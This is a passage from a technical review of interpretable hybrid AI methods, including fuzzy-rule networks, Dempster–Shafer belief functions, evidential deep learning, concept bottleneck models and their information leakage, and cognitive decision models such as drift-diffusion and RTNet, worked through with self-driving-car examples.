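Yong, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *KANFIS*, avoid this by adding the truth values of a rule's conditions instead of multiplying them. Developers can then choose the number of rules, and the number of parameters grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. The better of two versions classified 94.9% of the forest data correctly. On other datasets, it compares with older designs like this (the ordinary network is a small neural network without rules, and KAN is the additive network from which KANFIS takes its structure):

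| Dataset and measure | KANFIS, better version | Ordinary network | ANFIS, better version | KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCW, accuracy | 99.1% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Spambase, accuracy | 93.9% | 91.8% | 88.3% | did not finish |
| Health risk, accuracy | 79.3% | 70.9% | 74.4% | 77.8% |
| Power plant, error | 3.95 | 4.19 | 4.00 | 3.93 |

KANFIS is competitive, although the paper's claim that it outperforms all the other methods is too strong.

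The evidence for interpretability is weaker. Yong and colleagues reduced the number of rules to make the models easier to read, and printed the six most important rules for the power plant and six for health risk. They matched each rule to a textbook or a medical study and concluded that the model had rediscovered physical and physiological laws. These matches are evidence of what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. The paper reports neither the total number of rules nor any test with users, and nobody changed a rule to see whether the predictions changed accordingly.

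Some of the rules don't match their explanations. One rule gives "age is high" a weight of −0.30 in the score for high risk, so being old lowers that score, but the explanation beside it is that advanced age increases cardiovascular risk. Old age could still make high risk more likely if it lowered the scores for the other classes even more, but the table omits those weights. Another rule requires medium systolic blood pressure, but its explanation mentions high pressure.

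The word "and" causes a deeper problem. One power plant rule states that output rises if exhaust vacuum is low and humidity is low, and the model computes its effect as

$$0.2038 \times (2.31 \cdot M_{\text{vacuum}} + 1.61 \cdot M_{\text{humidity}})$$

If both conditions are fully true, the rule adds 0.80 to the output score. If vacuum is low but humidity is not low at all, the rule still adds 0.47, or 59% of its full effect. Under ANFIS's multiplication, it would add nothing, as most people would expect from "and".

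A single-layer KANFIS model, which the paper reports is often enough, therefore adds together one curve per input. It cannot represent, for example, that high blood pressure matters more in older patients. Plotting the curves would explain the model completely and faithfully. The printed rules are harder to interpret correctly because they suggest combinations of inputs that the model does not use.

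KANFIS also has a version meant to express uncertainty. It replaces each membership curve with a band between an upper and a lower curve, so "near" might be true to a degree between 0.5 and 0.7. But the system averages the upper and lower values before applying the rules, so the width of the band has no separate effect on the decision.

### Rules over learned concepts

The fatigue detector is more like the car example, because its rules use concepts that networks have learned. Jamalifard and colleagues recorded the eye movements and prefrontal blood flow of 18 people before and after a tiring half hour of visual search and mental arithmetic. Networks condensed 90 features into four concepts, such as "gaze stability", and a logic layer combined these using three fuzzy rules. The system was right 72.1% of the time on people whose data it had not trained on. It scored 72.0% without the logic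 layer, and the researchers accept that the layer mainly helps with interpretability.

Under one of the three rules, fatigue is likely if gaze stability or prefrontal activity is high. But both correlate negatively with fatigue, at −0.65 and −0.68. The system can still classify correctly because it also learns weights that can reverse a rule's direction. A supervisor who saw only the rule would get the correlation backwards and take a steady gaze as a sign of fatigue.

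Jamalifard and colleagues propose a check they call concept fidelity, which is the average absolute correlation between a person's concept values and the true labels. Across people, it correlates with accuracy at 0.84. The check could help find people for whom the system works badly. But it measures how well the concepts predict fatigue, so it does not establish that "gaze stability" measures gaze stability. It would also miss the reversed rule because it ignores the sign of the correlation.

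### A healthcare system with 99.4% accuracy

*Enhancing AI interpretation and decision-making* (Alijoyo, Janani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher figure, 99.4% accuracy, for a healthcare system that combines fuzzy rules with neural networks and uses game theory to refine the model. Accuracy was 90% for Naïve Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and 88.1% for a baseline labelled FNN in the abstract.

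The abstract does not give the dataset, the number of patients or the validation method behind these figures. These details matter a great deal. In the fatigue study, accuracy ranged from 66.9% to 80.3% depending only on how the researchers normalized the measurements. A test on new patients is also much harder than one on more records from the same patients.

The full title includes the phrase "cognitive computational models", but fuzzy rules, neural networks and game theory are cognitive models in the strict sense only if researchers fit them to human behavior. The abstract refers to advances in "AI interpretation" but mentions no test of the explanations, so the 99.4% may show that the system is accurate, but not that users can see why it reached a decision.

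### Giving weight to sets of answers

Belief functions address a different weakness of single probabilities, which is that 0.5 can mean either balanced evidence or none. Dempster–Shafer theory, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster and the mathematician Glenn Shafer, separates the two by assigning weight, called mass, to sets of answers as well as to single ones. All the masses add up to 1. Two sums then describe how well the evidence supports a set of answers $A$:

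$$\text{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad \text{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(B)$$

Belief counts only the mass that fully supports $A$, and plausibility counts all the mass that does not contradict it.

The red patch in the fog is certainly either a traffic light or a pedestrian's coat. With no further evidence, the whole mass of 1 goes to the set {light, coat}. "Light" and "coat" then each have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. Both require the car to stop, so "stop" has a belief of 1. Treating the two as independent, each with a probability of 0.5, gave "stop" a probability of only 0.75.

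Dempster's rule combines two sources of evidence. It multiplies every mass from the first source by every mass from the second and gives the product to the answers that both sets share. Some pairs share no answer, and their total $K$ measures the conflict. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Proximity-Based Evidence Retrieval for Uncertainty-Aware Neural Networks*, describe the last step, which divides the total for each set $A$ by the share of mass without conflict:

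$$m_{12}(A) = \frac{1}{1-K} \sum_{X \cap Y = A} m_1(X)\, m_2(Y)$$

Here $X$ is a set from the first source and $Y$ is a set from the second. The division discards the conflict and scales up what remains.

The rule requires independent sources. Suppose a detector gives a mass of 0.9 to "red" and leaves 0.1 undecided. If a developer enters the same output twice, the combined mass for "red" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 instead of 0.9. The product formula makes the same error for "red or red".

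Zadeh gave the best-known objection to the rule, which is that it can make a conclusion certain when both sources give it very little support. In his example, one doctor gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumor, and a second doctor, examining the same patient, gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis that neither has ruled out. The product of its two masses is 0.0001, but the conflict is 0.9999, so dividing by 1 − 0.9999 gives the tumor a mass of 1.

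Defenders can reply that the doctors' statements were too extreme, since each gave the other's diagnosis no chance. Suppose each doctor moves just 0.01 from the favored diagnosis to "any of the three". The remaining products are 0.0098 for meningitis, 0.0098 for concussion, 0.0003 for the tumor and 0.0001 for "any of the three". Dividing by their total of 0.02 gives meningitis and concussion 0.49 each and the tumor 0.015. The reply works for this case, but it also shows that a tiny change in the inputs can overturn the result. An explanation based on Dempster's rule should therefore report the conflict as well as the conclusion.

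### Similar cases and undecided ones

Gharoun and colleagues use the rule to decide when to trust an image classifier. Their system finds earlier images that the network represents in a similar way, combines the network's outputs for them, and marks the new prediction as certain or uncertain. On two standard sets of small photographs, this method led to fewer confident errors than a fixed limit on entropy, and a few retrieved images were enough. A user can look at these images, but they explain only why the prediction was marked certain or uncertain, because the classifier chooses the label without them. Gharoun and colleagues acknowledge that real sources rarely meet the independence requirement, and one network's outputs for similar images probably don't meet it either.

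Murtas and colleagues built a system that can leave a case undecided. Pretrained networks locate people and bags in surveillance images, and the system derives properties such as "the nearest person is more than 0.5 units from the bag". If every training image with a property belongs to one class, the system treats that property as sufficient evidence for the class. It leaves an image undecided if the image has none of these properties.

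In 20 tests on each of two datasets, the rules did not misclassify any images. On the smaller dataset, however, they left 41% of images undecided, including half of those with abandoned luggage. A decision tree learned the same rule for abandoned luggage but had to classify every image. The tree scored 0.89 on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 1.00 for Neuro-LENS. The difference may come largely from the undecided images. Whether leaving so many undecided is acceptable depends on whether a guard has time to check them.

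The system also computes scores called belief and plausibility for each class. Belief is the share of the class's sufficient conditions that an image meets, and plausibility is the share of its possible conditions. An image that met one of four sufficient conditions and two of nine possible ones would get a belief of 0.25 and a plausibility of 0.22. In Dempster–Shafer theory, belief can never exceed plausibility, so these scores are not the theory's bounds.

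### Networks that output evidence

Evidential deep learning applies these ideas inside the network. It replaces softmax with outputs that can't be negative, called evidence. For $K$ classes (here $K$ is a number of classes, no longer the conflict) with evidence $e_k$, the formulas are

$$S = \sum_{k} (e_k + 1), \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}$$

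where $b_k$ is the belief in class $k$, $u$ the uncertainty and $\hat p_k$ the expected probability. Suppose that the network outputs evidence of 8 for red, 1 for amber and 0 for green. The total $S$ is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12, so belief is 8/12 for red and 1/12 for amber, and the uncertainty is 3/12, or 0.25. The expected probabilities are 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08.

Ideally, a neon shop sign would get no evidence for any color, which gives an uncertainty of 1. A light that looks halfway between red and amber could get evidence of 50 for each, which would give an uncertainty of 0.03 and nearly equal probabilities for the two colors. Softmax cannot represent this difference, and an ensemble needs several networks to do so.

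Whether training produces such values is another matter. "Evidence of 8" sounds like a count of eight similar cases, but nothing in the network counts cases. One common training objective is the expected squared error, which for each class splits into two parts:

$$(y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second part shrinks as $S$ grows. With an expected probability of 0.75, it is 0.014 for a total of 12 and about 0.0002 for a total of 1,200. Training therefore favors higher evidence totals, however few images the network is trained on. Developers usually add a penalty for evidence that supports wrong classes. When labels are noisy, this penalty keeps the total from growing without limit, but the best total then depends on the penalty's weight. The best total is the same for a thousand images as for a million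 with the same mix of labels.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman made this criticism more generally in 2022, arguing that minimizing such a loss does not train a network to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Shen and colleagues added in 2024 that epistemic uncertainty should vanish with unlimited data, but the uncertainty these methods report does not. They interpret the methods as detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

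Under that interpretation, the methods can still be useful in practice. If unfamiliar images reliably get less evidence than familiar ones, a car can slow down whenever uncertainty passes a limit, even though an uncertainty of 0.25 has no fixed meaning. Some later versions add an explicit "unknown" class, and Gharoun and colleagues say this removes the need for an arbitrary limit. But saying that the model is uncertain because it has seen few such cases would not be a faithful explanation of the number.

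### Random-set networks

A newer alternative has the network predict belief functions over sets of classes. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) illustrates a random set with a die whose faces 1 and 2 are covered. If the die is fair, each visible face gets a mass of 1/6, and the set {1, 2} gets 1/3. A roll of 1 then has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1/3, and the gap between them reflects what the observer cannot see.

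Ten classes form 1,013 sets with two or more members, so a random-set network uses only some of them, such as 20. To choose a single class, it divides each set's mass equally among the set's members, which gives the covered faces 1/6 each. Manchingal reports that the networks are more robust than traditional approaches and better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

The criticism of evidential learning may apply here too. Training images normally come with a single correct class, so the network has no label for how much mass to leave on a set such as {light, coat}. Dividing the mass also removes the information that makes belief functions useful to a reasoning layer. For the patch in the fog, the division gives the light and the coat 0.5 each, and a layer that assumed independence would again calculate 0.75 for "stop". To get the correct answer of 1, developers would have to apply the car's rule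 to the set itself, before the network divides its mass.

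## Concept bottlenecks and the information that leaks through them

In the car example, a person wrote the rule and the network had to learn the concepts from labels alone. Developers of a concept bottleneck model instead collect annotations for the concepts and train a small layer to predict the label from the concept scores. The annotations prevent most reasoning shortcuts. But unlike a written rule, a learned layer can use any information in the scores that helps predict the label, even if it is unrelated to the named concepts.

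### Three ways to train

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the design on two tasks. In one, a model graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In the other, it sorted photographs of birds into 200 species by way of 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing color. They compared three ways of training:

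- Independent: the extractor learns from the annotations, and the layer learns from the true concepts. The layer receives the extractor's predictions only once the model is in use.
- Sequential: the extractor learns first, and the layer then learns from its predictions.
- Joint: both learn together by minimizing $L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{concept}}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

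| Training | X-rays: typical error in grade (scale 0 to 3) | Birds: misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Same network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by two to seven percentage points. It improved accuracy when the researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, keeping each species in the same kind of place during training and shuffling the places for the test. The network without concepts then got 62.7% of the birds wrong, compared with 48.2% for the joint model.

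### Correcting a concept

Suppose the car's network mistakes a neon shop sign for a red light and outputs 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". A person who notices the mistake can set "red light" to 0, which researchers call an intervention. The reasoning layer then recomputes the label, and under the car's rule the probability of "stop" falls from 0.92 to 0.2.

Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the annotated ones. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird photographs, raising accuracy from around 68% to 90% with an ordinary bottleneck took about 13 corrections per photograph.

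The independent model was slightly worse than the others before any corrections and the best after all ten, because its layer had learned from true concepts. One joint model, trained with $\lambda$ set to 0.01, got slightly worse when the researchers corrected its concepts. That setting had given the concepts very little weight in training.

These simulations assume that the person is always right and always certain. A radiologist may be only 70% sure that she sees a bone spur, but a layer trained on true concepts has learned only from 0s and 1s. Collins and colleagues studied uncertain corrections in 2023, partly with bird annotations in which people stated how sure they were. They reported that existing models had weaknesses handling them, and that training on uncertain annotations may help.

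### Giving concepts a distribution

Kim and colleagues proposed probabilistic bottlenecks in 2023. Their model represents each concept by a distribution over vectors instead of a single score, and carries the spread of that distribution through to the label. According to *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), uncertainty rose when the relevant part of a picture was hidden, and accuracy was lower when uncertainty was higher. A person with little time can therefore correct the most uncertain concepts first, an order that made interventions more effective.

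Stochastic bottlenecks, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues introduced in 2024, also model how concepts vary together. One way to do this is to give the scores behind the probabilities a joint normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$. If a person fixes the score of concept $i$ at $s_i$, the mean of every other concept $j$ moves to

$$\mu_j + \frac{\Sigma_{ji}}{\Sigma_{ii}}\,(s_i - \mu_i)$$

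The red patch in the fog is either a traffic light or a pedestrian's coat. Suppose the scores for traffic light and pedestrian each have a mean of 0 (a probability of 0.5) and a variance of 4, and their covariance is −3.6. If a person confirms the traffic light and the system sets its score to 3 (a probability of 0.95), the pedestrian's score falls to −2.7 (a probability of about 0.06). An ordinary bottleneck would leave the pedestrian's probability at 0.5.

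This reduces the number of corrections a person has to make, but one wrong correction can make other concepts wrong too. If the patch was actually a coat, the person's error has also lowered the model's estimated probability of a pedestrian to nearly zero. The car would then drive on under the emergency rule, which ignores red lights.

### A message in the second decimal

Suppose the car must also stop for ambulances, but nobody has annotated them. Half of the training images show a red light, a quarter show an ambulance and no red light, and a quarter show an empty road. No image shows a pedestrian. A layer that encodes only whether there is a red light represents the ambulance and the empty road identically, so a model that relies on it can get at most 75% of the labels right.

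Joint training can get around this. The extractor learns to output 0.10 for "red light" on an empty road and 0.11 if there is an ambulance. The layer learns to compute a score of $1000 \times (r - 0.105)$, where $r$ is the red-light value, and to turn it into a probability:

| Image | Red-light value | Score | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red light | 0.90 | 795 | 1.000 |
| ambulance | 0.11 | 5 | 0.993 |
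| empty road | 0.10 | −5 | 0.007 |

All the labels are now right. All the concepts are right too, because 0.10 and 0.11 both count as "no red light". Training favors this solution because, on an ambulance image, moving from 0.10 to 0.11 raises the concept loss by 0.011 but lowers the label loss from 0.693 to 0.007.

This is concept leakage. A person reading the explanation sees that the car stopped although it detected no red light. If the person corrects the 0.11 to its true value of 0, the score drops to −105 and the car drives into the ambulance's path.

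Information can leak through the order of the concept scores, without being encoded in their decimals. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe an animal classifier that rates "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and the reverse for dogs. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, but a layer that compares the two scores can tell the animals apart.

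### The demonstrations of 2021

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee x-ray models with only one concept each. A predictor given the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 that joint training reached with all ten concepts, so their single concept value must have carried much other information about the grade. Independent and sequential models stayed much closer to the predictor given the true concept, and the researchers suggested that independent training might be the only safe choice.

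Sequential training also leaked information. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and removed every four and five from the data. Both concepts were then false for every image, so they could not help predict whether a digit was odd or even. A layer trained on the extractor's probabilities for the two concepts was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

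The extractor had learned its concepts before anyone introduced the odd-or-even task, so its training did not encourage it to encode the answer. Its probabilities reflected how much each digit resembled a four or a five, which happened to help separate odd digits from even ones. Any graded score leaks information in this way.

In another experiment, the label was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had annotations for only two of them. When those two differ, as they do half the time, the third determines the label. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, the true values of the two annotated concepts allow a score of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model scored 0.999. Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unnamed value to the model for the missing concept, but it did not reliably represent that concept, and the named values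 still leaked information.

### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy cannot detect leakage, as the ambulance case shows. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts "male" by hiding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Researchers have therefore turned to information theory. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that soft scores $\hat c$ add about the label $y$ once the yes-or-no concepts $c$ are known:

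$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

In the ambulance example, half the images have no red light, and knowing this leaves one bit of uncertainty about $y$, so $H(y \mid c)$ is 0.5 bits. The second decimal removes all of that uncertainty, so the leakage is 0.5 bits.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use two scores. Concepts-task leakage compares what the predicted and the true concept reveal about the label:

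$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\{0,\; I(y;\hat c_i) - I(y;c_i)\}}{H(y)}$$

In the ambulance example, the true concept supplies 38% of the information about the label and the leaky value supplies all of it, so the score is 0.62. Interconcept leakage is a similar comparison between pairs of concepts.

One of their tests used two concepts and the rule "one or the other", which has the same form as the car's rule. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the values for the first concept followed the label more closely than they did the concept itself. On images of colored shapes, two models predicted all concepts and labels correctly. When the researchers entered the true concepts, one model kept its accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points.

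Across eight test settings, concepts-task leakage correlated with this kind of loss at 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure, the oracle impurity score. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) proposed another information-theoretic measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. They tested it mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it.

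Parisini and colleagues also looked for causes of leakage. It rose when $\lambda$ was low and when the scores could take any value instead of staying between 0 and 1. Removing some concepts increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons. In 7 of 9 comparisons, leakage was higher when the final layer was too simple for the task. This last result is awkward for interpretability, because developers choose a simple layer so that people can read it. If the true relationship is more complicated, training may move the complexity into the concept values, where people can't see it.

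### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before the layer receives it. In the ambulance example, 0.10 and 0.11 both become 0, so the concept no longer carries the extra information and accuracy drops back to 75%. How much accuracy a real system loses depends on how much its concepts leave out. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports results for bird classifiers trained with only 22 concepts. An independently trained model with minimal leakage identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a leaky one.

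Rounding may not stop every leak. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe a handwritten digit fairly well. Adding many irrelevant concepts to a bottleneck may therefore let it encode a rough copy of the image.

Havasi and colleagues add two things to yes-or-no bottlenecks. One is a side channel, a few unnamed variables that carry what the concepts miss. In the car, one of them might come to stand for "ambulance". To show how much a model needs its side channel, they define a completeness score:

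$$C = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

This is the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain. For the ambulance task it is 0.38, so the developer can infer that the named concepts leave out something important.

Havasi and colleagues also add an autoregressive extractor, which predicts the concepts one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account, much as the later diffusion models do. They report that it improved both concept accuracy and accuracy after corrections, compared with soft scores.

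They also report that the side channel raised label accuracy without harming interventions. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) claims instead that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and the ability to intervene. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a side channel may carry its own information about a concept, so correcting the named value changes only part of what the layer uses. Havasi and colleagues' model can make predictions without the channel when a full explanation matters more than accuracy, but it then loses the accuracy the channel added.

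### Whether some leakage is harmless

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal, because concept lists in practice are nearly always incomplete. Leakage is "benign", on this view, if the model keeps the information that the concepts lack and stores the information about each concept in the part that a correction changes. The second decimal violates the second condition, because correcting the red light also erases the information about the ambulance. If an unnamed value held that information instead, a person could correct the red light without losing it.

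The leaky bird classifier had 500 such unnamed values beside its 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga trained it with an extra loss term, the label loss when every concept is set to its true value. The model then improved as concepts were corrected. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs it weighted most heavily for each species were also in the top five of the model with minimal leakage, compared with 2.0 without the extra term. Two minimal-leakage models trained from different starting weights shared 4.5.

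Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions and still get much worse when someone corrects a concept. The layer has learned which concept values and unnamed values go together. Correcting a concept value leaves the unnamed values as they were, which can produce a combination that never occurred in training.

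They also point out that people rarely correct everything. In their bird experiments, each model had 50 concepts, and the researchers corrected them one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term, the models were better on average after all 50 corrections than before the first. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss at some point rose above its level with no corrections. A further training term, which penalizes any single correction that makes the prediction worse, cut this to 51.4%, with accuracy still at about 78%. The increases were small (the worst one averaged 0.0054 without the further term and 0.0004 with it), so the remaining harm may matter little for most birds. These are averages over many images, though, and could hide larger errors on particular ones.

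A model may leak information even if it improves with every correction. Concept embedding models represent each concept by two vectors, one for "yes" and one for "no", and a correction selects one of them. Developers usually train these models with random corrections. The extractor processes the image and can often predict which vector is correct, so it can learn to put more information about the label into that vector. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it in two of five datasets. When a person selects the correct vector, the model improves partly because of this extra information, so the improvement is poor evidence that the model uses the concept as people do.

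### More room for leakage, or less

Probabilistic bottlenecks pass on more numbers per concept than ordinary ones do, which could give leakage more room. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes this argument about concept embeddings, whose richer representations tend to amplify leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports Parisini and colleagues' two scores for four designs:

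| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The probabilistic bottleneck leaked most on both scores, about twice as much as the ordinary one on the first and three times as much on the second. The evidence is weak because it comes from one training run on discovered concepts. Parisini and colleagues also caution that the number of dimensions biases such estimates, so comparing single values with vectors may not be fair.

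The energy-based design has almost no leakage because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Information cannot leak through concepts that play no part in the decision, so a leakage score near zero does not mean that an explanation is faithful.

People could also correct probabilistic bottlenecks despite leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that with an incomplete set of bird concepts, these bottlenecks responded to corrections about as well as, or better than, independently trained models. Their training also included random corrections, so the doubt about alignment leakage may apply to them too.

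Much depends on how the uncertainty reaches the label. If the layer receives 0.11 as an input, it can learn to treat it differently from 0.10. A yes-or-no bottleneck of the kind that Havasi and colleagues describe uses the number only as a weight. It works out the label for "red light" and for "no red light" separately and averages the two. In the ambulance data, "no red light" means "stop" half the time, so

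$$p(\text{stop}) = r \times 1 + (1-r) \times 0.5$$

With 0.10 this gives 0.550, and with 0.11 it gives 0.555. The uncertainty still affects the result, but the message in the second decimal barely changes it. The car's original reasoning layer, which sums over combinations of concepts, is protected in the same way.

Modeling the correlations between concepts could remove one reason for leakage. Havasi and colleagues note that soft scores let the layer make up for an extractor that cannot represent how concepts depend on each other, for example that an animal with fur has no scales. A stochastic or autoregressive bottleneck represents these dependencies explicitly. However, none of the four designs in the table is stochastic, so the table's scores cannot confirm that stochastic bottlenecks leak less.

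Some of what these scores count as leakage may be legitimate uncertainty about a concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) includes a toy dataset in which one class can be detected only from such uncertainty. For the car, fog might push "red light" to 0.5, and a learned layer might learn that drivers often brake when the value is near 0.5. The 0.5 would correctly reflect the uncertainty about the light, but the car would be braking because of fog, which isn't in its list of concepts. If "fog" were added to the list, the explanation could include the real reason.

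## Models of human decision-making as the reasoning stage

A hybrid system can use a formal psychological model of human decision-making as its reasoning stage. Such models describe, for example, how a driver who sees a red shape through fog usually looks a moment longer before deciding whether to brake, how people guess what others intend, or how they choose between habits. Explanations from such a system use psychological terms such as caution, intention or memory. People understand these terms easily, but whether the terms describe the machine depends on how the cognitive model is connected to it.

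### Accumulating evidence up to a bound

The drift-diffusion model describes a choice between two options, such as "red light" and "no red light", as a random walk. A running total $x$ starts at 0 and changes as evidence arrives:

$$dx = v\,dt + s\,dW$$

The drift $v$ is the average rate at which evidence favors the correct option, $s$ is the amount of noise, and $dW$ is a random step with a mean of zero and a variance of $dt$. The person gives the correct answer if the total reaches $+a$ first and the wrong one if it reaches $-a$ first. The probability of a correct answer and the mean decision time are

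$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2va/s^2}}, \qquad \bar T = \frac{a}{v}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{va}{s^2}\right)$$

With the noise set to 1, these formulas give:

| Drift | Bound | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 73% | 3.70 |

Doubling the bound from 1 to 2 raises accuracy by 15 percentage points but more than triples the average decision time. To be right 90% of the time at a drift of 0.5, a driver would need a bound of 2.2 and would take 3.5 time units on average to decide.

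A driver with a drift of 0.5 and a bound of 1 is as accurate as one with a drift of 0.25 and a bound of 2. The first has better evidence but decides hastily, while the second has worse evidence but is more cautious. Their response times reveal this difference, which their choices alone would not. Psychologists can therefore use the model to explain the same accuracy in two ways. The parameter values are only relative, because multiplying drift, bound and noise by the same factor does not change the result of either formula.

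*Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* notes that such models capture how people trade speed for accuracy but cannot take images as input. The drift for each image therefore has to come from outside the model, and a neural network could supply it.

### RTNet

Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, combined an image network with a race model, a relative of the drift-diffusion model that keeps a separate total for each option. RTNet processes the same image several times, each time with weights drawn at random from a distribution learned in training, and adds the outputs to the totals. It chooses the first option whose total reaches a threshold. Suppose the options are "red light" and "no red light" and the threshold is 6. RTNet decides after 7 passes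 if a clear image gives "red light" 0.9 on every pass, and after 10 if a foggy one gives it 0.6.

Rafiei and colleagues showed 60 people handwritten digits from 1 to 8, each for 300 milliseconds and with visual noise added. Some trials stressed speed and others accuracy. RTNet reproduced the main patterns in the results. For example, it took longer on harder images and on those it got wrong, and it was more confident when it was right. The researchers concede that traditional cognitive models can do this too. Unlike those models, RTNet can also make predictions for individual images it was not trained on.

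They compared these predictions with a noise ceiling, which is how well the average of the other 59 people predicts one person's results. They also tested three other networks with variable processing times. The table shows how much of the ceiling each network reached:

| Network | Accuracy | Response time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTNet | 62.5% | 79.6% | 64.8% |
| CNet | 16.1% | 20.3% | 40.5% |
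| BLNet | 0% | 64.4% | 54.1% |
| MSDNet | 16.1% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

Some of this agreement arises because everyone is slower and less accurate on the noisier images. When Rafiei and colleagues analyzed each combination of noise and speed pressure separately, RTNet still predicted response times best, but it no longer predicted confidence significantly better than BLNet or MSDNet. RTNet was also too consistent, giving different answers to the same image 20% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

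*Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* reports that RTNet is difficult to fit to a particular person because it has too many parameters and runs too slowly. The researchers instead tuned two settings to the average results of the whole group. An RTNet threshold fitted this way does not measure how cautious any one person is.

The threshold is, however, an exact account of the machine, because it is a working part of RTNet and raising it makes the network take longer. "It decided late because the evidence built up slowly" is therefore a faithful explanation of the timing. The evidence totals don't explain why the network's output on a given pass favored a 3 over an 8.

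RTNet also differs from the foggy driver in that taking longer gives it no new information about the scene. It processes one fixed picture repeatedly, so extra passes only average out the randomness of its own weights. Its accuracy levels off at that of the averaged network, whereas accuracy in the drift-diffusion formula approaches 100% as the bound rises. A car that accumulated evidence over successive video frames would get new information, but if the same fog blurred every frame, each one would add less than an independent observation would.

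### Inferring a goal from actions

Cars also have to anticipate what pedestrians will do. Bayesian inverse planning assumes that people choose actions that suit their goals, and works backwards from the actions to the goal. If each action $a_t$ depends only on the goal $g$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_n) \;\propto\; P(g)\prod_{t} P(a_t \mid g)$$

Suppose that a person stands near a bus stop, and that 30% of the people there want to cross the road while 70% are waiting for a bus. The person steps toward the curb, which has a probability of 0.8 for someone who wants to cross and 0.2 for someone waiting. The probability of "cross" rises to

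$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = 0.63$$

If the person then looks toward the oncoming car, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for the two goals, it rises to 0.80.

These likelihoods usually come from a model of choice such as

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a,g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a',g)}}$$

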